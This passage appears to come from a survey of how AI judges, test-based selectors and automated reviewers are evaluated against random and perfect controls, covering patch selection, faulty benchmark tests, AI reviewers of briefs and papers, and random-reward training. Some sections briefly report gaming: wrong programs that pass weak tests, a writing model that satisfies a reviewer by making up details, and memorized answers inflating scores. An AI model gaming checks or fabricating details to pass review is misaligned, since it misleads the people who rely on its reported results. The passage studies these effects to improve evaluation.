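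A perfect pick gives the highest possible score only for a system that must submit one of the candidates unchanged. A system that combines edits from several candidates could score higher, because a combination can in principle solve a problem that no single candidate solves. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) combines patches in this way. On SWE-bench Verified, the best single system in its pool solved 396 of 500 problems, the combined patches solved 426, and a perfect pick would have solved 443. Combining patches therefore gained 30 problems over the best single system, compared with 47 for a perfect pick.

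Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, measure selection by the "generation-verification gap", which is pass@k minus the selector's score. The gap shows how many points are lost in selection, but it also depends on how many there were to gain, so even a random pick has a small gap when nearly every answer is right. Kwok and colleagues' judge leaves a gap of 5.6 points on Terminal-Bench V2 and captures 38% of the available gain. Comparing pairs of answers on GSM-Plus leaves a larger gap, 8.1 points, but captures 77% of the available gain.

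To shrink the gap, their system, Weaver, combines the scores of many judges and gives more weight to those that seem more accurate. The success rates of the 33 judges and scoring models they tested varied by as much as 37.5 points, so a simple average gives poor judges too much influence. Weaver on average scored 13.5% higher than a majority vote, and it needed correct labels for only 1% of the questions.

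They also calculated weights from the labels of the same answers the judges had to choose among, which raised the score by up to 11.2 points over a simple average. These weights are another kind of perfect control, since they show what ideal weighting could achieve but aren't available in practice. When they learned such weights from only 1% of the labels without Weaver's method, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average.

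### How a judge's errors fix the gain from more answers

If a judge scores answers on a scale, accepting only the highest scores lets through few wrong answers but also rejects some right ones. A lower threshold admits more of both. The ROC curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at every threshold. Dorner and colleagues showed in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for a single question, this curve and the generator's accuracy determine how much selection improves with more samples.

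With two answers, selection matters only when one is right and the other wrong. A random pick is then right half the time, and a perfect pick is always right. If the judge prefers the right answer with probability a, it achieves 2a − 1 of the gain from random to perfect selection. The probability a is also the area under the ROC curve, counting ties as half. On GSM-Plus, the judge's pairwise accuracy was 88%, which gives a predicted share of 76%, close to the measured 76.7%.

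In a large pool, several answers will usually reach the top of the judge's scale, so the result depends on how many of those are right. Only the start of the ROC curve matters then, where the judge is strictest. Take two invented judges and a generator that is right half the time on every question:

- Judge A gives a high mark to half of the right answers and to none of the wrong ones.
- Judge B gives a high mark to all of the right answers and to half of the wrong ones.

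Every other answer gets a low mark, and a coin toss or lottery settles ties. Both judges have an a of 75%.

| Answers in the pool | Judge A | Judge B | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 66.4% | 93.8% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 99.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |

With two answers to choose from, the judges do equally well. With eight, judge A captures 87% of the available gain and judge B captures 34%. Judge A misses many right answers, but a larger pool makes up for this by including more of them. A larger pool can't help judge B, because a third of the answers it marks highly are wrong no matter how many the generator writes.

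### Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

Like judge B, unit tests pass nearly every correct program and some wrong ones. Stroebl and colleagues measured the consequences on HumanEval, with each model writing at least 200 programs per problem. They used the benchmark's ordinary tests as the reviewer and the much larger HumanEval+ test set to determine which programs were actually correct.

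More attempts can't filter out wrong programs that pass the tests, and, as reported earlier, weaker models write more of them. Suppose 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, and a strong model is correct 85% of the time on its first attempt. Even with unlimited attempts, the weak model would be correct only 80% of the time. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that couldn't match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy, however many attempts they made.

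Using the ordinary tests both to select programs and to score them would have hidden this limit. Every wrong program that passed would have counted as a success, and the weak model's score would have kept rising with each attempt.

They also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when a wrong program does harm. A correct program earns one point, a wrong program that passes the tests loses a set number of points, and submitting nothing earns zero. The best number of attempts is often very small. Easy problems tend to get a passing program early, so the later attempts go mostly to hard problems.

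An invented example shows the effect. Half of 100 problems are easy, and each attempt at one has an 80% chance of being correct and a 5% chance of being wrong but passing the tests. The other half are hard, and each attempt has a 2% chance of being correct and a 10% chance of being wrong but passing. All other attempts fail, and after each failure the model tries again, up to the limit.

| Attempts allowed | Correct programs submitted | Wrong programs submitted | Correct minus wrong |
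|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0 | 7.5 | 33.5 |
| 2 | 47.9 | 12.3 | 35.6 |
| 3 | 49.6 | 16.2 | 33.4 |
| 5 | 51.0 | 22.6 | 28.4 |
| 10 | 53.1 | 33.0 | 20.1 |

Going from two attempts to ten adds about five correct programs and 21 wrong ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, two attempts are best. If the harm is four times the benefit, one attempt is best, and if it is six times the benefit, it is better not to use the model. A chart of the correct programs alone would make it look best to allow as many attempts as possible.

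Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open how model-written tests would change the results. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) gives some indication. Qwen3-32B wrote 16 patches for each SWE-bench Verified problem, and a perfect selector, which always picks a correct patch if there is one, would have solved 51.4% of the problems. Choosing by tests written by an AI agent solved 33.6%, and choosing by a checklist that an agent wrote for each problem solved 40.6%. The study also reports the result of picking at random, which makes it possible to distinguish a useful selector from one that merely has good patches to choose from.

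### When the benchmark's own tests are faulty

Most coding studies choose the perfect pick using only the benchmark's tests, rather than the true correctness assumed so far. Weak tests accept incorrect programs, and overly strict tests reject correct ones, for instance by requiring a function name that the problem description never mentions. Each fault changes the random and perfect scores by different amounts.

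Suppose a generator writes eight answers to each of 100 problems. All eight are correct on 60 problems and wrong on the other 40, so no selector could improve on 60%. But the tests are weak, and each wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing. A random selector therefore appears to score 62%. A perfect selector picks a passing answer whenever there is one, and with eight answers per problem, there is one for about a third of the 40 unsolved problems.

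In another set of 100 problems, every answer is correct. The tests are sound for 80 problems, but for the other 20 they accept only the quarter of answers that happen to meet an unstated requirement.

| | True score | Measured, random pick | Measured, judge that is never wrong | Measured, pick by the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tests | 60% | 62% | 62% | 73.5% |
| Overly strict tests | 100% | 85% | 85% | 98% |

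In both cases the available gain appears to be more than 11 points but is actually zero. A judge that always identified the correct answers would capture none of this apparent gain, while one that could predict what the tests require would do better, even if it was worse at identifying correct answers. But if strict tests reject every answer to a problem, all the scores fall together and the faulty problem looks unsolvable.

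OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, released in February 2026, examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, out of the benchmark's 500. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that some of the benchmark's problems were in frontier models' training data, and a model that has memorized a problem may satisfy a requirement that the problem's description leaves out. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

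These faults affect the results above. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' main experiment, the system failed on 118 problems. On 105, none of the eight patches passed the tests, and on the other 13, the judge chose a patch that failed when another had passed. They conclude that most remaining failures call for better patches rather than better judgement. But the 105 probably include many of the 82 problems with faulty tests, so some of the patches that failed may have been correct. The judge may also have chosen a correct patch on some of the other 13.

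In the larger pool from *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, only 57 problems had no passing patch, so at least 25 of the 82 faulty problems had one. Those problems raise the perfect pick's score, but a judge may have had no way to tell the passing patch from correct patches that failed.

Newer benchmarks still depend on their tests. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures how well newly written tests distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones, using 619 tasks, 342 of them from SWE-bench Pro. It labels 82,579 patches by running each benchmark's official tests. If an official test wrongly rejects a patch, a new test that correctly accepts it will lose marks.

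The same can happen to a reviewer. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's work by running its own tests and keeping the evidence. In one case, the benchmark rewarded a program that violated a condition stated in the task, and the system produced an input on which the program failed. If the system is scored against the benchmark's verdict, its correct rejection counts as an error.

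## AI reviewers of financial briefs and scientific papers

When a benchmark's tests are faulty, nobody can be sure which answers are right. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting errors in correct work, as Lijo (2026) did with short financial briefs in *Counting the Bandages*. Scientific papers have no answer key, so researchers who test AI reviewers compare the reviewers' verdicts with a conference's decisions or have other models judge the reviews. Even a perfect reviewer may not get a perfect score on these substitutes.

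### Planted errors in financial briefs

Each brief gives the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all, for the quarter ending in June 2026. The companies filed their results too late for the models' training data, so a model couldn't reproduce the figures from memory.

In the first part of the experiment, every draft brief contained one wrong figure, such as one from an earlier period or another company. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up a fixed number of lines in the companies' official statements, one at a time, before correcting the draft. Lijo used 25 drafts for each number of look-ups. An error counted as caught only if the reviewer replaced the wrong figure with the true one.

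| Look-ups | Random choice of lines | Reviewer | Perfect choice of lines | Share of the available gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 1 | 15% | 32% | 100% | 20% |
| 3 | about 42% | 48% | 100% | about 10% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

Lijo did not run a random arm, but gives 15% as the chance that one random look-up lands on a line that exposes the error. That is higher than one in nine, presumably because some errors show up on more than one line. The 42% is a reconstruction that assumes a third of the errors show up on two lines and the rest on one, an assumption that reproduces the 15%.

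Skill in choosing where to look can affect the reviewer's score only when it has between one and eight look-ups. With none, it has nothing to compare the figures with, so it catches nothing however good its judgement is. With nine, it can read every line, so opening them in random order would work just as well.

The reviewer's main decision is which lines to open, so the control should open the same number of lines but choose them at random. Tyen and colleagues used the same idea when they had a model restart its reasoning from a random step. Accepting or rejecting drafts at random would not be a useful control here, because every draft contains an error. Rejecting them all would always be right, but the brief would still need the correct figure. Lijo's reviewer rarely failed once it had found the right place. In a later part of the experiment, it corrected the error all 20 times that it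 opened a line exposing the error.

With one look-up, the reviewer caught eight of the 25 errors. Random look-ups would catch about four on average, and eight or more only about 2.5% of the time, so the reviewer probably chose better than chance. With three look-ups, it caught 12, compared with 10 or 11 for random ones, so it had no detectable advantage.

Much of the AI reviewer's skill may have been in noticing duplicates. When the wrong figure came from another company, the same number appeared twice in the draft. Across the tests with one, three and nine look-ups, the reviewer caught 89% of those errors, while its catch rates for the other kinds of error ranged from 44% to 67%. Random look-ups would catch about 52% of errors on average over the same tests.

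### When the reviewer decides how much to check

In the next part, the reviewer chose how many lines to open. Its prompt gave the share of drafts that contained an error, the time each look-up took (3 minutes), and the time lost to each missed error (10 hours). Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so a full check saves time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. In 96% of reviews, the reviewer opened either no lines or all nine, so its choice of which lines to open rarely mattered. It switched from none to all near the break-even rate.

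A single look-up would sometimes have lost less time than a full check. If 5% of drafts contain an error, the average time lost per draft is 30 minutes with no checking and 27 minutes with a full check. One look-up that finds 32% of errors reduces the loss to 23.4 minutes. With one random look-up the loss would be 28.5 minutes, more than with a full check, so a single look-up is worthwhile only because the reviewer can choose it better than chance.

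Lijo then told the reviewer in its prompt that 3% of the drafts contained an error, when 12 of the 40 (30%) did. The reviewer opened no lines in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed nine of the 12 errors. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer missed none.

Lijo used the first part's results to predict how many errors the reviewer would miss simply because it made fewer look-ups. The reviewer missed no more than predicted, so there was no sign that its judgement had got worse. Like matching a random reviewer's rejection rate, this comparison separates how much a reviewer checks from how well it chooses. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

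A final test used 20 drafts by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, with no planted errors. The reviewer opened every line and found nothing to correct. The drafts were all correct, so even a perfect reviewer would have added nothing. Writing and reviewing a brief this way cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write it alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

### Predicting a conference's decisions

In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) built an automated reviewer to judge papers written by their AI system. OpenAI's o4-mini writes five reviews of a paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject it. The researchers tested the reviewer on past submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that makes its rejections public, and counted a decision as right if it matched the conference's.

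They also report scores for random decisions and for rejecting every paper. The last row of the table shows how well one human committee at NeurIPS, a different conference, predicted a second committee's decisions. The targeting column can be calculated from the two error rates.

| | Accuracy | Accepted papers it rejected | Rejected papers it accepted | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ICLR 2017–2024* | | | | |
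| Random decision | 54% | 43% | 47% | 10 points |
| Always reject | 65% | 100% | 0% | 0 points |
| Automated reviewer | 65% | 17% | 45% | 38 points |
| *ICLR 2025* | | | | |
| Random decision | 51% | 48% | 50% | 2 points |
| Always reject | 56% | 100% | 0% | 0 points |
| Automated reviewer | 63% | 17% | 52% | 31 points |
| *NeurIPS 2021* | | | | |
| Human committee | 73% | 52% | 17% | 31 points |

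On the older papers, the automated reviewer was right no more often than a rule that rejects everything. To see why, suppose a conference accepts a share a of its papers, and a reviewer that ignores their content accepts a share x. The reviewer's expected accuracy is

ax + (1 − a)(1 − x)

The older ICLR sample has an acceptance rate of 35%, so accuracy rises from 35% for a reviewer that accepts every paper to 65% for one that rejects every paper. At a conference that accepts 5% of papers, a reviewer that rejects every paper would be right 95% of the time. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how the reviewer's acceptance rate compares with the conference's.

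The automated reviewer accepted about 58% of the older papers, far more than the conference did. It was right 65% of the time, about 17 points better than a random reviewer with the same acceptance rate, which would be right about 47.5% of the time. Comparing it only with a rule that rejects every paper would not show this.

Yamada and colleagues also show that accuracy can easily improve without better judgement. In a test with one review per paper, telling the model to reject when unsure raised its accuracy from 65% to 74% but barely changed its targeting, which went from 40 points to 41. Accuracy rose because the model rejected more papers, and most papers in the sample had been rejected. Telling it to accept when unsure lowered accuracy to 42% and targeting to 12 points, because it then accepted nearly every paper.

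In the first row, random decisions get 10 points of targeting, which must be due to chance. A chance result that large would be rare with the 1,000 papers in the older sample, so the row may come from a smaller sample. The formula gives the expected score of random decisions without this noise.

The reviewer's threshold also has to suit the venue. Yamada and colleagues submitted three AI-written papers to an ICLR workshop that accepts 70% of submissions, so always accepting would be right 70% of the time. With its usual prompt, the automated reviewer rated all three below the conference standard. After the researchers adjusted the prompt for workshops, it rated one above the bar, the same one the human reviewers had scored highly enough to accept. Picking one of the three at random would have matched the human reviewers a third of the time, so this match is weak evidence.

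### A second committee in place of an answer key

Yamada and colleagues have no list of the papers that truly deserved acceptance, so they use agreement between human reviewers as the standard. Their figures come from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which about 10% of submissions went to two independent committees. They treat one committee's decisions as the truth and grade the other's against them.

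Excluding withdrawn papers, the experiment covers 764 submissions. The two committees accepted the same 99 and rejected the same 462, so they agreed on 561, or 73.4%. A reviewer who rejected every paper would have agreed with the first committee on 558, three fewer. The second committee did show some judgement, since accepting papers at random at its own rate of about 26% would have produced only 61% agreement. Statisticians often correct agreement figures for chance because random decisions can produce this much agreement.

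The second committee is a reasonable substitute for a perfect reviewer because it shows how well competent people can predict such decisions. But it makes mistakes too, so a reviewer could score higher. Suppose each committee independently makes the right decision 84% of the time. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%. A reviewer that always knew the right decision would agree with either committee 84% of the time, 11 percentage points more often than the committees agree with each other.

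Agreement can also be high for the wrong reasons. If both committees favour a fashionable topic, a reviewer with the same preference will match them without being any better at finding flaws. Both committees can also miss the same flaw. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews found an error that the experimenters had inserted in a paper.

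On the older ICLR papers, the automated reviewer's targeting was 38 points and the human committee's was 31. A reviewer could beat a true ceiling by that much only by luck. Some of the lead may be because o4-mini saw those papers' decisions in training. On the 2025 papers, which are too recent for that, its targeting was 31 points, the same as the human committee's. The automated reviewer therefore predicts ICLR decisions about as well as one NeurIPS committee predicts another's, which is a narrower claim than saying that it reviews papers as well as people do.

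Some measures also change with the mix of papers. Yamada and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.62 for the automated reviewer on the older ICLR papers and 0.49 for the human committee. F1 combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that are right with the share of acceptable papers it finds. Accepting every paper in the ICLR sample would score 0.52, also higher than the human committee, because that sample contains a larger share of accepted papers than the committee's set. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of papers differ and that the comparison isn't exact.

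### Telescope proposals made worse on purpose

The public catalogue of proposals for time on the Hubble Space Telescope contains only successful ones, so Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *AstroReview*, made substitutes for rejected proposals by weakening the abstracts of accepted ones. They deleted about a third of the sentences, shuffled the rest, and replaced some specific details with vague ones. An open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-72B, then reviewed the originals and the weakened versions.

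They tested a single reviewer, then two reviewers with a summary decision, then the same setup with an added check for errors in the reviews. The last two columns are calculated from their results, assuming equal numbers of original and weakened abstracts.

| | Originals accepted | Weakened versions rejected | Rejected by a rate-matched random reviewer | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 79.8% | 58.5% | 39% | 38 points |
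| Two reviewers and a summary | 80.5% | 48.2% | 34% | 29 points |
| – with an error check | 87.1% | 46.7% | 30% | 34 points |

Wang and colleagues report as their main result that their system accepted 87% of the original abstracts. It rejected 46.7% of the weakened ones, which they describe as worse than random guessing because a coin toss would reject 50%. But a coin toss would also reject half of the originals, while the system rejected only 13%. A random reviewer with the same overall rejection rate as the system would reject about 30% of each group. The system therefore has some ability to recognize the weakened abstracts, which the comparison with a coin toss understates.

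The single reviewer had the highest targeting, so the table doesn't support the claim that the full system works best. The extra stages made the system more lenient, which raised its score on the originals and lowered it on the weakened versions.

A low score on the weakened abstracts may not be a fault. Wang and colleagues point out that a badly written version still describes an observation that a real committee chose to support. A reviewer that judged the science rather than the prose might accept many of these abstracts and lose marks for it. The highest score that good scientific judgement could achieve on this test is therefore unknown, and could be well below 100%.

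In a second experiment, Qwen revised proposals using the reviewer's comments, and the share that the reviewer accepted rose from about 33% to 99% after one revision. Qwen had also written the comments and decided which proposals to accept, and no human expert judged the results. A writing model can satisfy a complaint about missing detail by making the detail up. Wu and colleagues showed with plans that a reviewer's acceptance rate can rise while the share of valid work falls.

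The experiment also has no control for the revision itself, such as asking Qwen to improve each proposal without comments or with comments written for a different proposal. Even with such controls, independent experts would have to judge whether the proposals had improved.

### Removing criticisms that don't hold up

A paper review is usually a list of criticisms, which can omit a serious problem or include a serious criticism that the paper doesn't deserve. In *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured these two errors separately. Their system, EquiReview-R, checks each criticism in a draft review against the paper, removes or narrows the ones that fail, and searches for problems that the draft missed.

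These extra steps need about three times as many model calls as the draft review, which comes from an existing system, E3. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran E3 with nearly the same number of calls and output tokens as EquiReview-R, much as Mirzaei did for self-correction. In this control, the extra calls generated more criticism. Zhang and colleagues tested all three versions on 271 AI papers.

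| | E3 | E3 with matched computing | EquiReview-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per paper | 8.0 | 23.7 | 23.5 |
| Output tokens per paper | 8,900 | 24,900 | 24,700 |
| Papers with a serious omission | 14.4% | 13.7% | 12.5% |
| Papers with an unjustified serious criticism | 15.5% | 17.3% | 8.1% |
| Known issues covered | 95.4% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Criticisms per paper | 17.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 |

More computing alone slightly increased the share of papers with an unjustified criticism, so it can't explain EquiReview-R's improvement. Its shorter reviews might explain part of the improvement, because they have fewer chances to include an unjustified criticism. A random control would delete criticisms from E3's reviews at random until an average of 12.9 remained. If each affected paper has only one unjustified criticism, random deletion alone would lower the share of such papers from 15.5% to about 11.4%.

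Random deletion would also remove good criticisms, lowering the coverage of known issues from 95% to about 70%, or by somewhat less if several criticisms overlap. EquiReview-R kept its coverage at 95%, which is strong evidence that it did more than make fewer criticisms. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this control, so the scores for random deletion here are estimates from their averages.

The experimenters also tested the systems on pairs of papers, one with a planted problem and one without. EquiReview-R found 95.8% of the planted problems and raised a false criticism on 3.3% of the clean papers. The matched version of E3 found 96.7% and raised a false criticism on 10.8%. These results are easier to interpret because the experimenters knew which papers had a planted problem.

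For the 271 ordinary papers, two versions of GPT-5.6 separately judged whether each criticism was justified, and a third settled disagreements. The third was needed for 30% of items, most often because the first two disagreed about how serious a problem was. All three belong to the same model family, so they may make the same mistakes. As with human committees, agreement between them doesn't set an upper limit on reviewer performance.

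EquiReview-R also decides when a review is finished, and a random control for that decision needs no further experiment. The system stopped on 142 of the 271 papers, and eight of those reviews had a serious omission, compared with about 34 across all 271. Stopping on 142 papers at random would have left serious omissions in about 18 reviews. The difference is too large to be luck, so the system can evidently recognize some of its incomplete reviews.

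### Random assignment and random decisions

Kim, Deng and colleagues report a 2026 trial at the ICML conference in which the organizers randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. The conservative policy banned reviewers from using language models. The permissive policy let them use models to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work.

The policy made almost no difference to the outcome. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers in one group and 26.5% in the other, and average scores differed by 0.01. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and the senior reviewers who oversaw them rated them slightly higher.

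In the trial, each person was randomly assigned a set of rules to follow, then read and judged the paper. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so a difference between them can be attributed to the policy. This is different from using a random reviewer, whose judgements are themselves random.

But the trial can't show how good either group's decisions were. If every reviewer in both groups had accepted 27% of papers by lottery, the acceptance rates would have been just as close. Both groups could also accept the same share of papers but choose very different ones.

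The trial measures the effect of being given a rule, which is probably smaller than the effect of using a model, because many reviewers broke the rules. In a later survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy said they had used a model, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy. The trial also doesn't test AI reviewers, since neither policy let a model evaluate papers.

Organizers could test whether AI help improves decisions by combining random assignment with the NeurIPS design. They would send each paper to two independent committees, give both committees AI help on a randomly chosen half of the papers, and compare how often the committees agreed with and without it. Higher agreement might not mean better decisions, since two committees that consult the same model may agree simply because they get the same advice. Including papers with planted flaws would help, because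 organizers would know what each committee should have found.

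## Training a model on random verdicts

The loops described so far use verdicts to decide which answers to keep and which to send back. Developers also use verdicts to train the generator to write better answers. The random control is easy to adapt to training by rewarding answers at random and checking whether the model still improves.

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of answers to a training question, often 16. A program compares each final answer with the known correct one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Training then makes the tokens in better-than-average answers more likely and those in worse-than-average answers less likely. In GRPO, a popular algorithm, each answer's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right,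 each right answer has a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, every weight is zero and the question has no effect.

A model trained on random rewards should learn nothing. A wrong answer is as likely to get a positive weight as a right one, so over many questions the updates should cancel out.

### Five ways to hand out rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of random verdicts don't always cancel out. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, under five reward rules and tested it on the 500 competition problems of MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

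| Answers that earned a reward | Score after training | Gain over no training | Gain over random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 7.7 |
| Answers that matched the model's own majority vote | 76.5% | 27.1 | 5.7 |
| Answers that matched a common wrong answer | 73.5% | 24.1 | 2.7 |
| A random half | 70.8% | 21.4 | – |
| Any answer written in a box, as the prompt asked | 63.2% | 13.8 | −7.6 |

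Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from true rewards. Reward rates of 70%, 30% and even 0.1% all eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points, although at 0.1% only about one question per training step had a rewarded answer. With no rewards, the score stayed the same.

Unlike Qwen models, Llama and OLMo models generally stayed the same or got worse with random rewards. The two OLMo models improved substantially only with true rewards. Shao and colleagues also reran two published methods that train with few or no correct labels. Both improved Qwen models about as much as true rewards did, but mostly failed on other models. Much of the research on this kind of training had used only Qwen models.

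### A low starting score and a useful habit

Part of the gain comes from the low starting score. Shao and colleagues measured the starting score of 49.4% with the model's default prompt. With a prompt from another training project, the untrained model scored 63.2%, and with a passage of "lorem ipsum" placeholder text it scored 68.8%, only two points below the score after training on random rewards. Not every meaningless prompt helps, but the score with the default prompt clearly understates what the model can do.

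Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, also found that Qwen's official chat template lowers the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only restores the score the untrained model gets without the template. In an online critique, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training. The fresh attempts in Li and Li's proof experiment were also sensitive to wording.

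Unreadable answers explain some of the model's low starting score. Under the default prompt, the scoring program could read only 78.9% of the answers. If the rest had been right as often as the readable ones, the score would have been 62.6%, close to the 63.2% that the model reached when training rewarded it only for boxing its answer.

The model also has a habit that training can strengthen. It writes Python code in 65% of its answers, although it can't run the code and has to predict the output itself. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training on random rewards, 95.6% of answers contained code. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, or half of the gain. (These estimates overlap, because a better prompt may also encourage code.)

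The habit of using Python helps explain why other model families didn't benefit. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. But code can't be the only cause, because the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before when Shao and colleagues rewarded common wrong answers only if they contained no Python.

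### The clipped update

Shao and colleagues explain why random rewards might strengthen a habit by pointing to clipping, a rule that keeps the model from changing too much at once. In their setup, GRPO made eight updates on each batch of answers. Once a token's probability has risen more than 20% above its value when the model wrote the answers, a positive weight no longer raises it, but a negative weight still lowers it. The reverse applies once the probability has fallen more than 20% below that value.

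Random weights therefore stop cancelling at the limits, and on average they push a token's probability back towards its starting value. A token that starts at 2% reaches its upper limit at 2.4%. A token that starts at 85% would have an upper limit of 102%, which it can't reach, so this push never lowers its probability. The push can still raise it if it falls below 68%. On average, likely tokens become more likely, and so do habits made up of them.

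Shao and colleagues tested this by training with and without clipping. Runs with clipping improved consistently, while runs without it showed no meaningful improvement on average, though some rose sharply. However, two of the three ways they removed clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth, so the lack of average improvement may partly reflect less training. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that under random rewards, scores stayed flat with two simpler methods, RLOO and REBEL, but could move considerably in either direction with GRPO and its predecessor PPO.

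Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the score often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculate that the effect of clipping on the training objective is at least 17 times smaller than the unclipped part. The runs are a better objection than the calculation, which only compares sizes. The unclipped part averages to zero under random rewards, whereas a small effect in a constant direction can add up over thousands of updates.

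### Questions the model had seen before

Wu and colleagues suggest instead that the model had already seen the test. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked for a continuation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer 53.6% of the time. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

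They then trained Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic, which it can't have memorized. True rewards steadily raised performance past the best of 16 answers from the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step calculations and almost none on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones made performance collapse.

This comparison isolates memorization imperfectly, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways and the true reward gave partial credit for close answers instead of a plain 1 or 0. New competition problems are a closer comparison. Shao and colleagues found that the four substitute rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points on the 2025 AIME, which was written after these models were released. Random rewards had added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME. Each contest has only 30 problems, so the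 figures are rough.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorization inside the model. As they trained Qwen on incorrect rewards, the answers to MATH-500 questions became more probable, while the full text of question and answer became less probable. In Llama and OLMo, both became less probable. The researchers also traced the recalled answers to particular middle layers, and found that scaling selected neurons in those layers could raise or lower the score on contaminated benchmarks.

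However, Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The same change could happen because the model began giving readable answers or switched to Python. They also chose a second benchmark, MinervaMath, as a case of contamination because its score shifted so much. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen the first 60% of each MinervaMath question in their audit, it completed fewer than 1% of the questions. The model may remember the answers without the exact wording of the questions, but format and habit explain the score shift at least as easily.

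Chen and colleagues object that random rewards also helped a model outside the Qwen family. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on a stronger model's reasoning, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, though this unclipped run later collapsed. But they describe both its base model and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500, so it isn't a clean counterexample. A smaller Qwen-Math model, which is also probably contaminated but gained much less, is better evidence for their view.

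They propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If n of G answers are right, true rewards give the right answers a total of n(G − n)/G above the group average, and random rewards on average remove all of that advantage. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are right and 3 when 12 are right. But because the whole advantage is lost in every case, random rewards don't favour right answers on average. The formula may explain why strong models train more steadily, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

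The best-supported explanation is that random rewards strengthen what the model could already do. On MATH-500, that probably includes recalling many answers, because the gains shrink or disappear on new questions. Qwen's starting score was low, partly because of the default prompt, so it could improve by recalling answers it had already memorized. Clipping is a plausible reason why random updates favour existing behaviour, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. *Mirage or Method?* also links these effects to the untrained model's ability on the task, as measured by pass@k. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

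### What to subtract

If random rewards raise a model's score, the training procedure has an effect even without information about which answers are right. The value of that information is the gain from correct rewards minus the gain from random ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards added 29.1 points and random rewards added 21.4, so the information accounts for 7.7 points. With 500 questions, sampling error alone is about 5 points either way, and results also vary between training runs.

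That variation can be large. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) repeated random-reward training eight times from each of several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during its original training. Excluding the earliest checkpoint, where nothing changed, 23 of 56 random runs raised the score, 32 lowered it and one left it the same. Six of the eight runs improved at one checkpoint and all eight got worse at another, so a researcher who did only one random run could have concluded that the procedure helps, or that it does harm. All 14 runs with true rewards improved.

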